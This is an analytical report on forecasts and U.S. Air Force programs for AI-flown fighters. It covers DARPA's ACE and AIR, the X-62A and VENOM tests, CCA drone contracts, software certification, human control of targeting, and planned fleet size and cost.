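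Lockheed Martin has also tested missile evasion on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026) reports the company's count of more than 100 test points, but these flights did not pit the AI against a human pilot either. As of December 2026, no announced test has had an agent use its own aircraft's sensors to find a human opponent and then fight that opponent at close range. The Air Force expected to install the X-62A's new radar and test it on a few flights by the end of 2026, before more demanding tests in early 2027.

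## When AI would fly combat aircraft in service: the forecasts and the Air Force programs

On the day Falco beat Banger, Colonel Javorsek said that even if DARPA already had a perfect system, putting it into a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16 would take about ten years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the technology would most likely end up in uncrewed aircraft and would first take hold in more advanced "tactical autopilots". An agent that flew the entire aircraft was "still quite a ways off".

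In August 2020, Javorsek predicted that AI-flown F-16s would still be ten years away once a perfect agent existed. Falco was far from perfect, since it relied on exact data about its opponent's position, so his forecast implies a date some way past 2030. The forecast could be proved wrong only if an F-15 or F-16 squadron received such an agent before August 2030.

### AI in crewed fighters

In DARPA's plan for crewed jets, the pilot would be a battle manager who chose targets and weapons while the AI flew the dogfight. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot then at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute in Germany, found this hard to imagine. Ichaso pointed out that the turn that wins a fight may also make the pilot black out, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether the AI could then fire on its own. Even if the pilot stayed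 conscious, waiting for approval might lose the shot. Ichaso thought it more likely that pilots would keep flying while AI gave them information, warnings and help with defensive maneuvers. Removing the pilot from the jet would prevent the blackouts, but the AI might still have to wait for a human to approve the shot.

Elon Musk had gone much further in February 2020, six months before the contest, when he told an Air Force audience that "the fighter jet era has passed". That was wrong in 2020 and is still wrong in 2026, when the Air Force is buying drones to accompany its crewed F-22s, F-35s and future F-47s. Crewed fighters may yet disappear, but Musk didn't say when.

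Hitchens (2020), in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, reports that Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, was confident the next crewed fighter would carry an AI copilot in a supporting role. He was speaking in December 2020, days after an AI "copilot" called ARTUµ had flown aboard a U-2 spy plane. He saw no need to wait for a human partner for cheap drones. "For many missions, we're ready today," he said of letting AI fly them alone.

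Roper treated drones and crewed jets differently because he expected enemies to find ways to fool the AI. He argued that programs learn games such as chess and Go from fixed rules, but people at war break the pattern, and an adversary can exploit any rules the AI has wrongly inferred. Something similar happened to Falco when a player later found a weakness in it. The Air Force could accept losing cheap drones that way. Roper expected pilots of crewed jets to develop an instinct for when the AI was performing badly and take back control.

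It is too early to judge his copilot forecast, because the F-47 is not yet in service. His drone forecast has come true only in testing. AFRL's agents flew the XQ-58A drone less than three years after he spoke, but the Air Force does not expect operational AI-flown fighters until near the end of the decade.

Among crewed jets, the VENOM F-16s at Eglin come closest to what Javorsek described. Contractors designed their conversion kit under ACE and connected it to the flight controls and sensors without altering the F-16's core software (DARPA, 2026). The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control. Pilots spent about a month checking the modified aircraft in flight before an AI agent took the controls, and they stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agent (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

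The kit matters for Javorsek's ten-year forecast because the X-62A was one of a kind, while the Air Force has hundreds of ordinary F-16s. If engineers can add an agent without rewriting the software that keeps the jet flying, they avoid part of the work he allowed for. But the VENOM jets are test aircraft. DARPA says they are for developing agents under AIR, and it has described the eventual users as pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

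Here the pilot still directs several aircraft, as in the battle-manager idea, but the AI flies the other jets, and the pilot no longer has to sit in a jet while the AI flies it in a dogfight. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI as routinely flying mock dogfights, with combat beyond visual range as the next step. General Valpiani was cautious about that step, saying in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of a real war.

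DARPA had also raised the possibility of handing ACE to the Air Force in 2024. But in July 2026 a DARPA officer still managed the successor program, AIR, with an AFRL official as his deputy, and the Air Force flew the aircraft.

### The certification problem

Someone has to formally certify that an agent is safe to fly before a squadron can use it. Roper said in December 2020 that the Air Force was just beginning to work out how to do this, which he compared to judging when a human pilot has trained enough to go on operations. There was still no method in April 2024, when Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported Valpiani's concern about the lack of one.

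The difficulty is partly that a machine's reasoning can be opaque. An examiner can read a hand-written rule and check what it will do in each case, but must judge a trained neural network mostly by how it behaved in tests. A dogfight can produce far more situations than anyone can test.

The VENOM flights do not show that anyone has since solved this, because a pilot in the cockpit can switch the AI off, so safety never depends on the AI alone. When the Air Force announced the CCA contracts in June 2026, it did not explain how it would clear those jets' software for service. It may accept more risk in an aircraft with nobody aboard, although a drone can still hit a crewed fighter or people on the ground.

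The plan to update CCA software frequently could make the problem worse. An operational jet would have no safety pilots like those on the X-62A, so the Air Force would need another safeguard or a way to approve each new version quickly.

In 2024, Valpiani expected work like ACE's to "augment but not necessarily" replace what people do, and he called the replacement of pilots a "speculative, almost philosophical" matter. His example was the F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system, which takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The system resembles the autopilots that Javorsek had in mind, but it was already in service when he spoke, so it cannot count as a success for his forecast. The Air Force is still building its plans around crewed fighters, which so far fits Valpiani's forecast, but most other outcomes would have fit it too.

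### The first orders for uncrewed fighters

Javorsek's expectation that uncrewed aircraft would come first looks sound. On 17 June 2026, the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44, the first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Mehta and Marrow (2026) report in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that the two aircraft's mission is air superiority, or control of the sky. VENOM, by comparison, is still a test program.

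The U.S. Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may sell the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won money for a first six-month competition. The Air Force plans to keep one or two for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six companies must follow a government-owned standard that lets the software move from one type of jet to another.

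By that summer the winning software has to meet the Air Force's criteria for initial operating capability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Those criteria apply to the program, and a unit still has to receive the jets, train with them and learn to maintain them before it can use them in combat.

Both designs have now fired a missile. Anduril's prototype launched one from under its wing in July 2026, and General Atomics' launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range, from its internal bay in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both jets fired real missiles at simulated targets over the Mojave Desert. The tests showed that the jets could carry and release a weapon, which any armed drone must do whether a person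 or an AI makes the decisions. They are weaker evidence about the AI, because the article does not specify what part the software played in choosing the target or when to fire.

### What the software decides

The Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous". They are meant to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with what Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as minimal direction from the pilots they accompany.

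It is less clear who picks the targets. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett helps run the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized unit in Nevada that is preparing CCAs for service. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes his example of what the exercise would check: "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" His example suggests that a pilot marks the target. That would fit the views of General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who in December 2024 argued for human-machine teams and against an air force of drones that choose targets for themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*.

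Neither officer's statement makes clear whether the pilot must also approve each shot. This matters for Kendall's warning that a human in the loop will lose, because marking a target once would delay the drone much less than approving every shot. Kendall said in May 2024 that the people who build, test and use such machines remain responsible for them, and that the United States still had to work out how to hold those people accountable, Defense One reported.

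The battle manager may not always be in a cockpit. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that pilots should direct CCAs when a mission needs quick changes, and command centers should direct them when many aircraft have to concentrate on one objective. Pilots would need fast, high-capacity data links and software simple enough to use in combat. DARPA originally assumed that a pilot freed from flying could attend to other aircraft, but a pilot who leads CCAs from an ordinary fighter still has to fly the fighter.

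### How much of ACE is in the CCA

In April 2024 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A tests would help inform the CCA's development, and DARPA expects AIR to support the CCA too. The clearest connection is Shield AI, which owns Heron and is competing to be the CCA's main software supplier. Slides from the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* show Shield AI's software paired with Anduril's jet, and Collins's software with General Atomics' jet.

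Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November 2026 Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation and carried out air combat tactics beyond visual range, both for the first time. These tasks are very different from Falco's gunfights. Although Shield AI inherited the team that won with Falco, Hivemind may not include that agent. It also may not have learned its tactics by reinforcement learning, since engineers can write formation flying and missile tactics as explicit rules.

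AIR will probably arrive too late to shape the first CCA software much. Its agents are planned to start with one-on-one fights, and the Air Force plans to choose its main supplier by summer 2027. The common software standard could let suppliers add AIR's methods later, if they prove good enough.

ACE may have contributed more by giving pilots experience with AI than by supplying code. On a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, a speaker said the X-62A had helped the Air Force learn how far operators could trust autonomy, and that VENOM might do the same in future. General Mark Kelly, who had led the command that supplies the Air Force's fighters, insisted that the pilots who would fly with CCAs had to be satisfied that they were safe before the service bought thousands of them. Otherwise, he said, the pilots would resist the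 aircraft.

The Air Force has followed Kelly's advice only in part. It ordered production jets six months before CCAs were due to join crewed fighters in a large exercise. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff, and the company's test flights stopped for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. But the first orders are for far fewer than thousands of jets, and a software supplier earns its full license fee only if the people who use its product say it meets their needs.

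The exercise, Emerald Flag, is the first real test of Kelly's point. Two jets of each type left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada at the start of December 2026 and flew about 1,785 miles to Florida. Bartlett expected them to join crewed fighters in a small attack on enemy air power, and to build "intangibles like trust". The Air Force told DefenseScoop it will release only limited details afterwards, so outsiders may not learn whether the pilots were satisfied.

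### Kendall's 2030 and the size of the fleet

A week after his X-62A flight in May 2024, Kendall predicted that the Air Force would have "uncrewed aircraft that are carrying weapons in the force by about 2030". He evidently meant jets that fly themselves, since the Air Force had already been flying armed MQ-9 drones by remote control for years. The forecast is not yet due, but the production contracts and missile shots put it on course, and Trevithick and Altman still give the target for operational service as "toward the end of the decade". The Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech in September 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*), but it has not yet declared a CCA unit ready for combat.

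The planned number of Collaborative Combat Aircraft has changed more than the planned date. When five companies were still designing aircraft for the first batch, TWZ's *Everything New We Just Learned About The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* put that batch at 1,000 jets or more. By July 2024 the plan was to field at least 1,000 by the late 2030s (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). In June 2026 the Air Force kept about 1,000 as its eventual goal but discussed buying just over 150 by the end of the decade. Three months later it raised its nearer-term target to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

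The budget request fits the lower number better. The price of a CCA is classified, but the Air Force says it is meeting its goal of about a third of the cost of an F-35. Mehta and Marrow put a recent F-35A at $82.5 million, which would make a CCA about $27.5 million. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, enough for 36 at that price if all the money went on aircraft. At that rate it would buy about 145 in four years, close to the goal for the end of the decade, and about 217 in six years, through fiscal 2032. To reach 500 by then, it would have to more than double its yearly spending or pay less than half as much for each aircraft.
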